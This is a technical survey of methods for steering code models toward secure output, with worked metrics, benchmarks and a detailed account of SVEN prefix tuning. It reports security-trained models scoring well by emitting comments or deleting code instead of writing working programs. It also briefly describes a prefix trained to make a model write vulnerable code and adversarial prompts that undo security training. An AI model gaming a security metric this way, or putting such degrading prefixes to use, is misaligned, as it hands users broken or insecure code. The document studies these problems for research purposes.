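# Steering code models toward secure output while keeping the code correct

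## Working code that is insecure, and the ways to steer a model away from it

A code model is a language model trained on large amounts of source code. It writes programs from a description or continues code that a programmer has started. GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an early coding assistant, in June 2021, and developers now use such models to write whole features as well as single lines. The programs often work, but some also contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as hand over a private file. Researchers in secure code generation look for ways to make a model write fewer of these flaws without making it worse at programming.

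### How a code model writes a program

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a function name or a run of spaces. From the prompt and whatever it has written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. A decoding procedure then picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker appears or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole program with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is therefore a product:

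P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Every factor also depends on the prompt. The choice of each token is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At a low temperature, the most likely token is nearly always chosen. The same prompt can produce a secure program on one run and an insecure one on the next, so researchers generate many programs per prompt and report rates.

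A single generation step can determine whether a program is secure. Suppose a model is completing a Python function that sends a file to a browser, and has just written `send_`. It may continue with `send_file`, which sends the file at whatever path it receives, or `send_from_directory`, which rejects paths outside a named folder. With hypothetical probabilities of 70% for the first and 30% for the second, about seven in ten programs will be vulnerable, though the rest of the code may look much the same.

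Training sets those percentages. As He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, write it out, the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the product above:

L = −log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define the network, to make L small over a huge collection of human code. L falls whenever the model gives more probability to the token the human author wrote, whether or not the code is safe. Where most public examples of a task leave out a check, training rewards the model for leaving it out too. Old code in the training data makes the problem worse. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) give password storage as an example. Programmers once considered the MD5 hash function adequate, old repositories still use outdated hashes, and Copilot kept suggesting them.

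Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one insecure pattern from public code into models: a few lines of JavaScript that serve files from a folder but also let a visitor reach files outside it. The pattern first appeared around 2010 and spread through question-and-answer sites and teaching material. The team found 1,756 exploitable projects on GitHub that contained it. When they asked popular chatbots for a simple file server, 76 of the 80 programs they got back were open to the same attack. Those chatbots included GPT-3.5, so the count is out of date. The link is also only a correlation, since nobody retrained a chatbot without the vulnerable code. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, made a more direct comparison on a smaller scale. They trained one model on code free of detectable vulnerabilities and another on the unfiltered original,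 and concluded that secure training data matters, although this kind of filter can only remove what a detector finds.

### A worked example: returning a file from a safe folder

Take a web application in Flask, a Python library for building websites. A visitor requests an image by name, and the function must return that image from the folder `/images`. Here is the obvious solution:

```python
@app.route("/picture")
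def picture():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    return send_file(os.path.join("/images", name))
```

This code has a flaw called path traversal. It returns the right image when a tester asks for `cat.png`, but an attacker can ask for `../etc/passwd`. The operating system reads `../` as "go up one folder", so the joined path leads out of `/images` to the file that lists the machine's user accounts. A name that starts with a slash also works. CodeQL's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, which documents a rule that detects this mistake, notes that `os.path.join` returns only `/etc/passwd` when that is the second argument.

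The repair changes one line:

```python
    return send_from_directory("/images", name)
```

Flask's `send_from_directory` function passes the visitor's path through a helper called `safe_join`, which checks that the result stays inside the folder being served (Flask documentation, *send_from_directory*). Ordinary requests still work, and the attacker gets an error. "Secure" here means secure against known attacks. A January 2026 advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-21860* (2026), records that `safe_join` had let through certain special device names on Windows and needed a fix.

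An ordinary test does not distinguish the two versions. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, use almost exactly this task, and they designed their unit test to pass both `send_file` and `send_from_directory` because it checks only that the program works. People miss the difference too. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, observe that wrong code is often easy to spot, while a vulnerability in working code is harder to see, especially for developers who know little about security. Even a developer who tries the attack can wrongly conclude that the code is safe. In the file servers that Akhoundali and colleagues studied, the filename is part of the web address, and browsers usually remove `../` from an address before sending it. The attack then fails in the browser but works from a program that sends the address unchanged.

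Now consider a third answer to the same request:

```python
@app.route("/picture")
def picture():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    # find the image in the folder
    # and send it back to the visitor
```

A file server that never sends any files is useless, but an evaluation that counts only vulnerabilities would score it as highly as one that works and is secure. Fu and colleagues show a similar answer from a model that had gone through security training. Given the start of a function that should check whether a web address responds, the model added comments but no code. A method that pushes a model toward answers like this will raise its security rate, which is the share of programs judged secure whether or not they work. Researchers therefore now score security and function on the same program.

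### Classes of flaw and the tools that find them

Researchers sort vulnerabilities by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of numbered classes that the American organisation MITRE maintains. Path traversal is CWE-22, and SQL injection, where a visitor's input becomes part of a database command, is CWE-89. The classes form a tree. MITRE's *CWE-22* places path traversal under a broader class about names that resolve to the wrong thing, and above two narrower ones, CWE-23 for tricks with `../` and CWE-36 for paths that start from the root. So a method said to work on classes it never trained on may have trained on nearly the same mistake under another number. One piece of code can also fall under several numbers. Pearce and colleagues give a few lines of C that read in the length of a shopping list and reserve memory for it without checking the value, and they count at least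 five classes that fit.

A static analyzer looks for insecure patterns in code without running it. CodeQL, Bandit and Semgrep recur in this literature. For path traversal, a rule can trace the filename from the web request to the call that opens the file, and raise an alarm if nothing along the way makes the path safe. Analyzers are practical to run on thousands of programs, but they may flag code that is harmless in its setting, and they miss insecure code that fits none of their rules. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from SecurityEval, an early benchmark. On the same Copilot programs, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and human inspectors found it in 73.84%. A security rate based on an analyzer alone may therefore be far too high.

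A functional test runs the program with ordinary input and checks the result, while a security test runs it with attack input and checks that the attack fails. To test for path traversal, Akhoundali and colleagues put a file of random text outside the served folder, start the server, and request the file through many spellings of the attack. They mark the program vulnerable if the random text comes back. A positive result is very hard to dispute, but the test can miss vulnerabilities because it tries only the attacks on its list and works only on programs that start. When the team manually started 30 popular projects that its pipeline had failed to run, 9 were vulnerable.

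### The starting point: Copilot in 2021

Pearce and colleagues set off much of this research by finding that about 40% of the programs Copilot completed for them were vulnerable. They wrote 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program in Python, C or the hardware language Verilog, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, which gave 1,689 usable programs. They checked these for vulnerabilities with CodeQL, or by hand where CodeQL could not determine the answer. In the scenario with the image function above, 5 of 23 programs allowed path traversal, including Copilot's top-ranked suggestion. On a similar task in C, 17 of 18 did.

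The researchers chose scenarios in which a naive solution would contain a flaw, so the 40% is a rate for risky tasks and a poor guide to everyday code. It is probably too low even for those tasks, because they checked each program for only one class of flaw and counted unfinished completions as safe. They also did not check whether the programs worked, so the comments-only function would have counted among the safe 60%. Newer models do better, but Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 of them and found no model family whose working code is always secure.

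### Where a method can act

Changing the prompt is the easiest approach and open to anyone, but the results are uneven. When Akhoundali and colleagues asked chatbots for a *secure* file server, 56 of 80 programs were still exploitable. When they asked for a plain one and then told the chatbot to secure it, 42 of 80 were. Showing the model good code is no more reliable. Pearce and colleagues found that database code already in the file, safe or unsafe, had the strongest influence on whether Copilot's next database query was safe. But *SoK* (2025) reports an experiment with 200 vulnerable functions from 75 classes, in which models that saw the patched version reproduced flaws no less often than models that saw the vulnerable one. It concludes that the insecure patterns are entrenched. That may be too strong a conclusion from a null result on 200 functions, but the two findings together give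 little reason to rely on good examples alone.

Other methods reach further into the process, and the step-by-step account of generation shows where each one takes hold.

The model generates each token from hidden states, which are internal vectors computed from all the earlier tokens. Prefix tuning trains a short sequence of extra vectors and places it before the prompt, where it acts like earlier text that makes safe code more likely. The model's weights stay fixed. In He and Vechev's experiments, the prefix was about 0.1% of the size of the model.

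Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on chosen examples of secure code. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the model writes its own programs and is rewarded for those that score well, for instance on tests or with an analyzer. Because both methods change the weights, they affect everything the model writes afterwards, including programs with no security problem to avoid.

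Constrained decoding leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged but restricts which tokens can be chosen. For the image function, it could forbid `send_file` or require `send_from_directory`. This takes no training, but someone has to know in advance which string is right for the task.

A method can also edit the activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes text, for example by adding a fixed vector at one layer during generation. Other methods start from finished drafts by the base model, which is the model before any security method is applied. An analyzer loop runs a static analyzer on the draft and gives the report back to the model for another attempt. Best-of-n generates n programs and keeps the one that a ranking rule ranks highest.

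| Where the method acts | Typical method | Extra training of the model | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added vectors | Prefix tuning | Of the vectors only | Weights |
| Weights | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Yes | Weights |
| Token choice | Constrained decoding | No | Token probabilities at every step, and control over the pick |
| Internal activations | Adding a vector at a layer | No | The network's internals while it runs |
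| Finished draft | Analyzer loop, best-of-n | No | Text only, so an ordinary API is enough |

A company that sells access to its model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, can use any method in the table on that model. So can anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. Customers of a closed model are mostly limited to prompting and the method in the last row.

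Any of these methods might raise a security rate. To judge whether one is worth using, a developer also needs to know how much working code is lost, since a model can become "safer" by writing comments instead of code. The gain should also extend to vulnerability classes that were absent from the method's training data. A model that has learned to call `send_from_directory`, for example, has not necessarily learned anything about database queries. The gain also has to hold under adversarial prompts, which are reworded or padded with misleading context so that a hardened model writes insecure code again. The 2021 study had already found that rewording only the comments in a prompt, without changing their meaning, could change whether Copilot's top suggestion was safe.

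## Measuring security and correctness together

He and Vechev's 2023 paper on prefix tuning reported security as a rate that later papers adopted. The model writes n programs for a prompt. The evaluator discards duplicates and programs that do not compile, which leaves m programs, and an analyzer judges s of those secure:

security rate = s / m

Nothing in this fraction depends on whether a program does its job. The usual measure of that is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the functional tests. If c of the n programs pass, the estimate for one prompt is

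pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k programs come from the ones that fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. A benchmark's score is the average over its prompts, and duplicates count every time they appear.

Fu and colleagues proposed two measures that combine security with function. Let b be the number of programs that pass both the functional tests and the security check:

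secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

secure@k_pass = 1 − C(c − b, k) / C(c, k)

For k = 1, secure-pass@1 is b/n, the share of all generated programs that are secure and work, or the secure-and-correct rate. Secure@1_pass is b/c, the share of working programs that are secure, and it counts as zero for a prompt where no program works.

### Two worked examples

Fu and colleagues give an example in which the security rate far exceeds a developer's chance of getting secure code. A model writes ten programs, of which nine are identical and vulnerable and one is secure. Removing duplicates leaves two programs, one of them secure, so the security rate is 50%. But a developer who asks once has a 10% chance of getting the secure program. If all ten programs work, pass@1 is 100% and both combined measures are 10%.

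Now suppose the ten programs all differ and all compile. Six pass the functional tests, and three of those six are secure. Of the four that fail, three are secure. The middle column below gives the four measures for these programs. The last column gives the same measures after a security method deletes the vulnerable lines from the three working but vulnerable programs, which makes them secure but stops them working.

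| Measure | Original model | After the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 6/10 = 60% | 9/10 = 90% |
| pass@1 | 6/10 = 60% | 3/10 = 30% |
| secure@1_pass | 3/6 = 50% | 3/3 = 100% |
| secure-pass@1 | 3/10 = 30% | 3/10 = 30% |

The method has produced no additional programs that are both secure and correct, so secure-pass@1 is unchanged, yet the security rate has risen by half and secure@1_pass has doubled. A paper that reports secure@1_pass therefore needs to report pass@1 as well.

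A model scores higher at larger values of k. In the original column, secure-pass@2 is 1 − C(7, 2)/C(10, 2) = 1 − 21/45, or 53%. That figure is useful to a developer who can tell which of two programs is secure. For someone who takes the first answer, the relevant value is k = 1.

Secure-pass@1 gives no credit to a program that fails one test out of ten. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, consider this too strict, since a developer can often repair such a program in a few minutes. Their alternative, SAFE@k, averages a partial score over k programs. A vulnerable program scores 0, and a secure one that passes a fraction f of its tests scores

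(e^f − 1) / (e − 1)

SAFE@1 gives a secure program 0.38 if it passes half its tests and 1 if it passes them all. The choice between SAFE@1 and secure-pass@1 can change which method ranks higher. On one model, Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding scored higher on secure-pass@1 but lower on SAFE@1 than PromSec, which rewrites prompts using an analyzer's findings. Partial credit also depends on how someone divided the task into tests, so secure-pass@1 is easier to interpret.

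### Why separate test sets hide the cost

Early papers measured security and correctness on different prompts. *SecCoder* (2024), which adds a retrieved example of secure code to the prompt, is typical. It samples 25 completions for each security prompt, drops duplicates and programs with errors, and computes the security rate with CodeQL. It measures correctness on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests.

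HumanEval problems are mostly small exercises with little to attack, and Dai and colleagues note that models score nearly 100% for security on such sets. A method could therefore teach a model to write only comments whenever a prompt involves a web request. The HumanEval score would stay the same because none of its problems involve web requests, and the security rate would rise because the security prompts have no functional tests. Both reported scores would be accurate, and they would show a security gain with no loss of correctness, even though the model no longer wrote any code for web requests.

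On their own benchmark, Fu and colleagues measured a security rate of 71.91% but a secure-pass@1 of 29.14% for He and Vechev's prefix-tuned model. On one prompt about cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script ends up in a web page, the security rate was 100% and secure-pass@1 was 4%.

Dai and colleagues applied four published methods to the model DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with unit tests. To see how programs break, they read through cases where a working but insecure program had become a "secure" one that no longer worked. Depending on the method, 60% to 92% of these cases came from deleting the vulnerable code. In one case, only the imports and the function's first line were left. A few outputs were meaningless, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. For one fine-tuning method, a quarter of the 20 cases still had a security flaw that all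 three analyzers had missed.

### How the main benchmarks judge a program

A benchmark that scores both properties on the same program needs prompts that are likely to elicit a security flaw and precise enough to test. Fu and colleagues' benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 such prompts in C, C++ and Python, covering 34 vulnerability classes. The team adapted them from two older sets of security prompts that had no tests. One old prompt asked for C code that copies 100 characters into memory. The new version also asks for code that prints them, so that a test can check the output. Another prompt relied on a MySQL server, which the team replaced with a database in a local file. Many of the tests check the output or the state of a file afterwards, while others check only that the program calls a suitable function with the right arguments. For security, the evaluator runs two analyzers, CodeQL and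 Sonar, and counts a program as vulnerable if either reports a flaw.

CWEval, by Peng and colleagues, replaces the analyzers with security tests. It has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 classes of weakness. As Santos de Moura and colleagues describe it, each task is to write a single function that involves a risky operation, with no mention of security. Each task has two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional tests and one that passes both the functional and security tests. The pair shows that a secure solution exists and that the tests distinguish it from a working but insecure one.

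*Is Your AI-Generated Code Really Safe?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also uses functional and security tests in CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks. Its SecEvalPlus subset has 140 tasks in which the model writes a program from a specification instead of completing existing code.

*BaxBench* (2025) tests whole applications instead of single functions. In each of its 392 tasks, which combine 28 scenarios with 14 web frameworks, the model writes a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The evaluator starts the server in a container, an isolated environment on the test machine, checks that it answers ordinary requests correctly, and then attacks it over the network. The application counts as insecure if any exploit succeeds. With models from early 2025, exploits succeeded against about half of the applications that had passed the functional tests. SusVibes and RealSec-bench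 use tasks inside existing repositories.

A benchmark can be too hard for small models, which are often used to test methods that need a model's weights. A small model may fail so many tasks that little working code is left to make secure. On the easy tasks of AutoBaxBench, an automatically generated relative of BaxBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model writes working code about 5% of the time. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and presents a pipeline that filters tasks by difficulty. A language model first writes Python tasks that combine up to three risky activities, such as running shell commands and parsing XML. The pipeline keeps a task only if a 3-billion-parameter model can solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flags the solution from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. From 298 combinations of activities, the pipeline kept 101 prompts.

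RiskyPy has no tests. Instead, GPT-5.1 judges whether each program works, and the analyzers Bandit and Semgrep are used to check whether it is secure. Two small models wrote working code for 57% and 72% of the prompts, but only 10% and 5% of their programs were free of Bandit alarms. The last two figures are low partly because the tasks were selected using the same analyzers. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used a 73-task version of RiskyPy and had GPT-5.1 judge security too, so that methods guided by an analyzer would not also be scored by it.

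| Benchmark | Tasks | Check of function | Check of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGuard+ | 91 completions, C/C++ and Python | Unit tests | CodeQL and Sonar |
| CWEval | 119 functions, five languages | Tests | Tests with attack input |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 tasks, Python | Tests | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 392 web backends | Tests on a running server | Exploits on a running server |
| RiskyPy | 101 single-file programs, Python | LLM judge | Bandit and Semgrep |

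The prompt sets are so small that a few prompts can decide a comparison. If one of CodeGuard+'s 91 prompts goes from always failing to always succeeding, the average rises by 1.1 points. Under ordinary sampling, the prefix-tuned model beats its base model on CodeGuard+ by 3.07 points of secure-pass@1, a gap that about three such prompts could produce. Fu and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals by rerunning the same prompts with new random seeds, so the intervals reflect variation between seeds but not the variation that a different set of prompts would introduce.

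Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that reported gains are incomparable because papers use different datasets and analyzers. Results for the prefix-tuned model support this. Its security rate, calculated with the same formula, was 92% in He and Vechev's own evaluation but 72% on CodeGuard+.

### How much analyzers miss

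In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) reported an often-cited gap between what CodeQL and human inspectors found in Copilot's code. They wrote 130 Python prompts, each targeting one of 75 vulnerability classes, and had Copilot and an open model called InCoder complete them. They then checked the completions for the targeted flaw in three ways.

| Programs with the targeted flaw, of 130 | CodeQL | Bandit | Reading by hand |
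|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 24 (18.46%) | 14 (10.77%) | 96 (73.84%) |
| InCoder | 20 (15.38%) | 12 (9.23%) | 88 (67.69%) |

The prompts should have favored CodeQL, since 36 of them came from examples of bad code in its documentation. All three checks still ranked the two models in the same order, and Siddiq and Santos suggest that analyzers may be good enough for a quick comparison.

Dai and colleagues ran three analyzers on the same set of programs from one fine-tuned model. CodeQL rated 98.8% of them secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. The analyzers also disagreed about whether PromSec improved security. On two of the models, Bearer rated PromSec's programs less secure than the unmodified model's, while Bandit rated them more secure. A reader who saw results from only one analyzer would have misplaced confidence in them.

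The team also checked a small sample by hand and found that 21 of the 42 programs in their results were vulnerable. CodeQL caught 2 of the 21, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. CodeQL raised no false alarms, while Bandit raised 2 and Bearer 6. Counting a program as vulnerable when any of several analyzers flags it, as Fu and Dai both do, catches more flaws but also includes every tool's false alarms. It still misses flaws for which no tool has a suitable rule. Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working SecEvalPlus programs that failed a security test.

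If analyzers missed the same share of flaws in every method's code, the measured security rates would be too high, but comparisons between methods would still hold. That assumption is weakest for methods that use an analyzer during training or generation. Such a method steers the model away from the patterns the analyzer detects, so the remaining flaws are more likely to be ones the analyzer misses.

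### LLM judges

A language model can check code for flaws that no rule describes, but early attempts to use one as a judge made the opposite error from analyzers, flagging sound programs as vulnerable. In the same sample of 42 programs, Dai and colleagues' first judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs but also flagged 18 of the 21 sound ones. It reported that one program leaked secrets into its log, although the program kept no log. Llama 3.3-70B labeled all 42 programs vulnerable, so its verdicts did not help distinguish the vulnerable programs from the sound ones.

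Newer judges are more discriminating, and the main difficulty now is finding a human standard to check them against. For RiskyPy, three experienced Python programmers judged whether 30 generated programs worked, using the same definition as the GPT-5.1 judge. One rejected 3 of the programs and another rejected 24. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The majority vote still matched the judge on 26 of 29 programs, and Chenail-Larcher and colleagues conclude that the judge is conservative but consistent. That reading is generous, because when three people differ mainly in strictness, their majority vote is roughly the middle person's verdict. The match therefore suggests only that GPT-5.1 is about as strict as a moderate reviewer. Running the programs on test input would have provided better evidence.

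Security is no easier to agree on. Lunghi and colleagues asked two engineers to label 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or not. One labeled 30 secure and the other 17, and they gave the same label to 33 programs (kappa 0.36). GPT-5.1 agreed with each engineer on a little under three quarters of the programs, more often than the engineers agreed with each other. On the 33 programs they agreed on, it matched their label about 85% of the time. An error rate of about 15% on these clearer cases is tolerable for detecting a large improvement, but it is a serious problem for detecting a gain of three or four points, unless GPT-5.1 makes the same mistakes on code from both methods being compared.

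### Security tests

Security tests avoid most of these disagreements, but they cover only the attacks on their list, so a pass rate of 60% means that at most 60% of the programs are secure. Functional tests have the same limit, which is why Santos de Moura and colleagues call code that passes them "functionally plausible" rather than "correct". A security test can also be too strict, for example if it fails a secure program for returning an empty result instead of an error message.

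Benchmarks differ in how they treat broken programs, which causes a less obvious problem. On SecEvalPlus, a program generally has to work to pass its security tests. In Lunghi and colleagues' results for the unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 10.0% of programs passed the security tests and 9.3% passed both the security and functional tests. On BaxBench, a server that does not run properly can escape every attack. The specification requires the server to accept connections from outside its container, but one Semgrep rule flags that setting as insecure. A model that follows the rule typically makes the server reachable only from inside the container, so the exploits cannot reach it.

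When Lunghi and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-flash with an analyzer loop called FDSP, the share of its BaxBench servers that an exploit could breach fell from 32.1% to zero. But the loop had also changed the address on which the servers listen, so the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 2.4%, and the share that were both secure and correct fell from 38.9% to 2.4%.

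## Experiments with prefix tuning

SVEN, which He and Vechev published in 2023, is the prefix-tuned model that scored 92% for security in one evaluation and 72% in another. Researchers still use it as the standard example of the approach, as in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), an audit that uses adversarial prompts. SVEN consists of two prefixes for the same code model. One steers the model toward secure code and the other toward vulnerable code, and the user attaches only one of them. He and Vechev built the vulnerable-code prefix to test how far an attacker could degrade a model, but it also helps to train the secure one.

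### What the prefix adds to a model

Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced the technique for text generation. It relies on attention, which lets earlier text influence later text. For every token it reads, a model stores a key and a value at each layer. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys and uses the results to compute a weighted average of the values. A prefix is a set of extra keys and values placed before the prompt. They don't correspond to actual words, so training can set them to any numbers, whereas a written instruction can use only the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary.

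He and Vechev worked mostly with CodeGen-2.7B, an open model from 2022 with 2.7 billion weights. The prefixes for this model are eight positions long and amount to 0.094% of its size. Training them took one hour and less than 40 GB of GPU memory. Detaching the prefix restores the original model exactly.

### The security fixes and the masks

SVEN learns from pairs of functions, one from before a programmer fixed a vulnerability and one from after. He and Vechev started from three existing collections of GitHub commits and inspected the commits by hand, because many were unsuitable. One collection was built by searching commit messages for keywords, so it included a change to a directory name as a path traversal fix because the message contained words such as "path" and "fix". Other commits mixed a real fix with unrelated tidying, or used a function that exists in only one project.

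The inspection left 803 pairs, or 1,606 functions in Python, C and C++, from nine vulnerability classes. SQL injection is the largest class with 408 functions, and integer overflow is the smallest with 86. A single training run covers all nine.

Most of a function stays the same when someone fixes it. The edited part determines whether the function is secure, so the training treats edited and unedited code differently. A mask m labels every token: mₜ is 1 if token t belongs to the edited part and 0 if it does not. One pair in the training data fixes cross-site scripting by escaping the content of a web page:

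```python
content = await self.content                      # before
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)   # after
```

A character-by-character comparison labels only `markupsafe.escape(` and the closing bracket in the secure version. The fix deleted nothing, so the comparison labels nothing in the vulnerable version, and that version would contribute nothing to training. He and Vechev therefore compare secure functions by character and vulnerable functions by line, which labels the whole vulnerable line as edited.

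### The three loss terms

For a training function, secure or vulnerable, let P_match(xₜ) be the probability of its token xₜ under the model with the matching prefix, P_other(xₜ) the probability with the opposite prefix, and P_base(xₜ) the probability with no prefix. All three depend on the earlier tokens, and the sums below run over all tokens in the function.

The language modelling loss is the ordinary training loss, restricted to edited tokens:

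L_LM = −Σ mₜ · log P_match(xₜ)

It trains the secure prefix on the fixed version above to make `markupsafe.escape(` more likely, and trains the vulnerable prefix on the version before the fix to produce the line without escaping.

The contrastive loss pushes the two prefixes apart on the same tokens:

L_CT = −Σ mₜ · log [ P_match(xₜ) / (P_match(xₜ) + P_other(xₜ)) ]

Suppose a token from a fix has a probability of 60% with the secure prefix and 20% with the vulnerable one. It adds −log 0.60 = 0.51 to the language modelling loss L_LM and −log(0.60/0.80) = 0.29 to the contrastive loss L_CT. If the probabilities dropped to 6% and 2%, it would still add 0.29 to L_CT but would add 2.81 to L_LM. The language modelling loss therefore prevents training from ending with a secure prefix that almost never produces the fix, which the contrastive loss alone would allow as long as the vulnerable prefix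 produced it even less often.

The last term applies to unedited tokens and keeps the model close to its original behaviour there:

L_KL = Σ (1 − mₜ) · KL(P_match ‖ P_base)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum of P(v) · log(P(v)/Q(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero when P and Q are identical. If the base model splits its probability 70/30 between two tokens and the prefix changes the split to 90/10, the penalty at that position is 0.12.

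The complete loss is a weighted sum, in which the two weights control the strength of the second and third terms:

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

No term in the loss depends on whether a program runs. He and Vechev acknowledge that the KL penalty is an indirect proxy for functional correctness, and they suggest rewards from unit tests as future work. The loss can allow broken code in two ways. First, nothing in it keeps the model close to its original behaviour on edited tokens. Second, the penalty is applied to functions that people wrote, but in use the model continues its own text, where one odd token can lead to a context absent from the training data.

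### Results in the original paper

He and Vechev tested SVEN on 18 unfinished programs from the same nine classes, most of them adapted from the 2021 Copilot study. They drew 25 completions of each program at a temperature of 0.4, checked them with a CodeQL query for the flaw its task was likely to provoke, and repeated the experiment ten times. The secure prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's average security rate from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. The secure prefix also raised the rates of CodeGen models with 350 million and 6.1 billion weights from about 60% to above 85%.

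On the image function with the path traversal flaw, one of the 18 tasks, the secure prefix raised the security rate from 65% to 89%. On average, though, only about 10 of the 25 completions with the prefix counted, because the others were duplicates. On other tasks, the model learned to check whether a memory allocation had failed and to test an array index against both the lower and upper bounds. The secure prefix lowered the security rate on only one task, which involved using memory after freeing it, and the drop there was 11.3 points.

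For functional correctness, He and Vechev used HumanEval:

| Model | pass@1, base | pass@1, secure prefix | pass@100, base | pass@100, secure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 6.7% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 14.0% | 11.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 18.6% | 16.9% | 52.2% | 50.9% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.7% | 16.8% | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| SantaCoder-1.3B | 13.8% | 13.2% | 38.5% | 37.3% |

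He and Vechev describe the reductions as minor and acceptable. That is fair for pass@100, which barely changes, but less so for pass@1 on CodeGen-2.7B, the model with the headline security result. Its pass@1 falls from 14.0% to 11.7%, so a programmer who takes the first suggestion gets about one-sixth fewer working programs.

### The trade-off between the weights

He and Vechev also retrained the prefixes for CodeGen-2.7B with different loss weights and measured the security rate and HumanEval pass@10 each time. Raising w_CT from 0.25 to 4 improved security while pass@10 stayed about the same. Beyond 4, security remained good but pass@10 fell considerably.

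Raising the KL weight had the opposite effect. As w_KL rose from 0.1 toward 1.6, functional correctness recovered and security control stayed effective, although at these low settings the model still wrote less working code than the original. Above 1.6, the penalty preserved correctness but kept the model so close to its original behaviour that security suffered. He and Vechev chose 4 for the other weight and 1.6 for w_KL. The best KL weight differs between models, so they used 2.0 for CodeGen-6.1B and 3.2 for InCoder and SantaCoder.

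The sweeps show that pushing harder toward secure code eventually makes the code less correct. The real loss may be larger than they measured, because the prefix presumably changes the output most on security-sensitive prompts, and HumanEval has few of those.

The quality of the training pairs mattered more than their number. He and Vechev trained another version on all 15,207 function pairs from the original commits, about 19 times as many as in the small set. This version took about 19 times as long to train and did worse on both security and functional correctness. They reused the settings chosen for the small set, so separate tuning might have narrowed the gap, but the result suggests that mislabelled fixes can cancel the benefit of a much larger collection.

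The choice of mask also affected security control, which was weakest when the mask did not separate edited from unedited code. Prompting the model with a plain comment that labeled the following code as secure had no effect. When He and Vechev fine-tuned the whole model on the same functions with such comments in front, security control still failed and the model lost its ability to write working code.

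### The re-test on CodeGuard+

In 2024, Fu and colleagues ran the published secure prefix for CodeGen-2.7B on CodeGuard+. They kept the original sampling settings, drew ten completions for each of the 91 prompts, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

| Measure | CodeGen-2.7B | With SVEN's secure prefix | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.65% | 71.91% | +18.26 |
| pass@1 | 49.89% | 42.95% | −6.94 |
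| secure@1_pass | 40.86% | 51.80% | +10.94 |
| Secure-and-correct rate | 26.07% | 29.14% | +3.07 |

Pass@1 and the secure-and-correct rate are both percentages of all generated programs, so subtracting the second from the first gives the share that work but are vulnerable. With the prefix, that share fell from 23.8% to 13.8%. Out of every hundred programs, ten fewer were working but vulnerable, three more were secure and correct, and seven more did not work. These are net changes, because programs generated with the prefix can't be paired with programs generated without it.

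The prefix reduced the share of working programs that were vulnerable from 48% to 32%, but it also produced more than two extra broken programs for each extra program that was both secure and correct. A team that cannot review generated code might accept this tradeoff, because the first test usually reveals that a program is broken but may not reveal that it is vulnerable. The prefix is of little benefit to a programmer who mainly wants more usable code.

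Beam sampling, a different way of choosing tokens, helped more than the prefix did. It extends several partial programs in parallel, 25 in this experiment. It raised the unmodified model's secure-and-correct rate from 26.07% to 33.77% without security training. Adding the prefix brought the rate to 36.30%, and Fu and colleagues' own method, constrained decoding, did better still.

Despite the average gain, the prefix also caused large losses on some prompts. Of the 91 prompts, 33 belong to the nine classes that SVEN trained on, where the prefix should do well. On 11 of those 33, the prefix left the security rate the same or higher but lowered the secure-and-correct rate. On the cross-site scripting prompt mentioned earlier, the unmodified model had a security rate of only 22.8%, but adding the prefix lowered the secure-and-correct rate from 18% to 4%.

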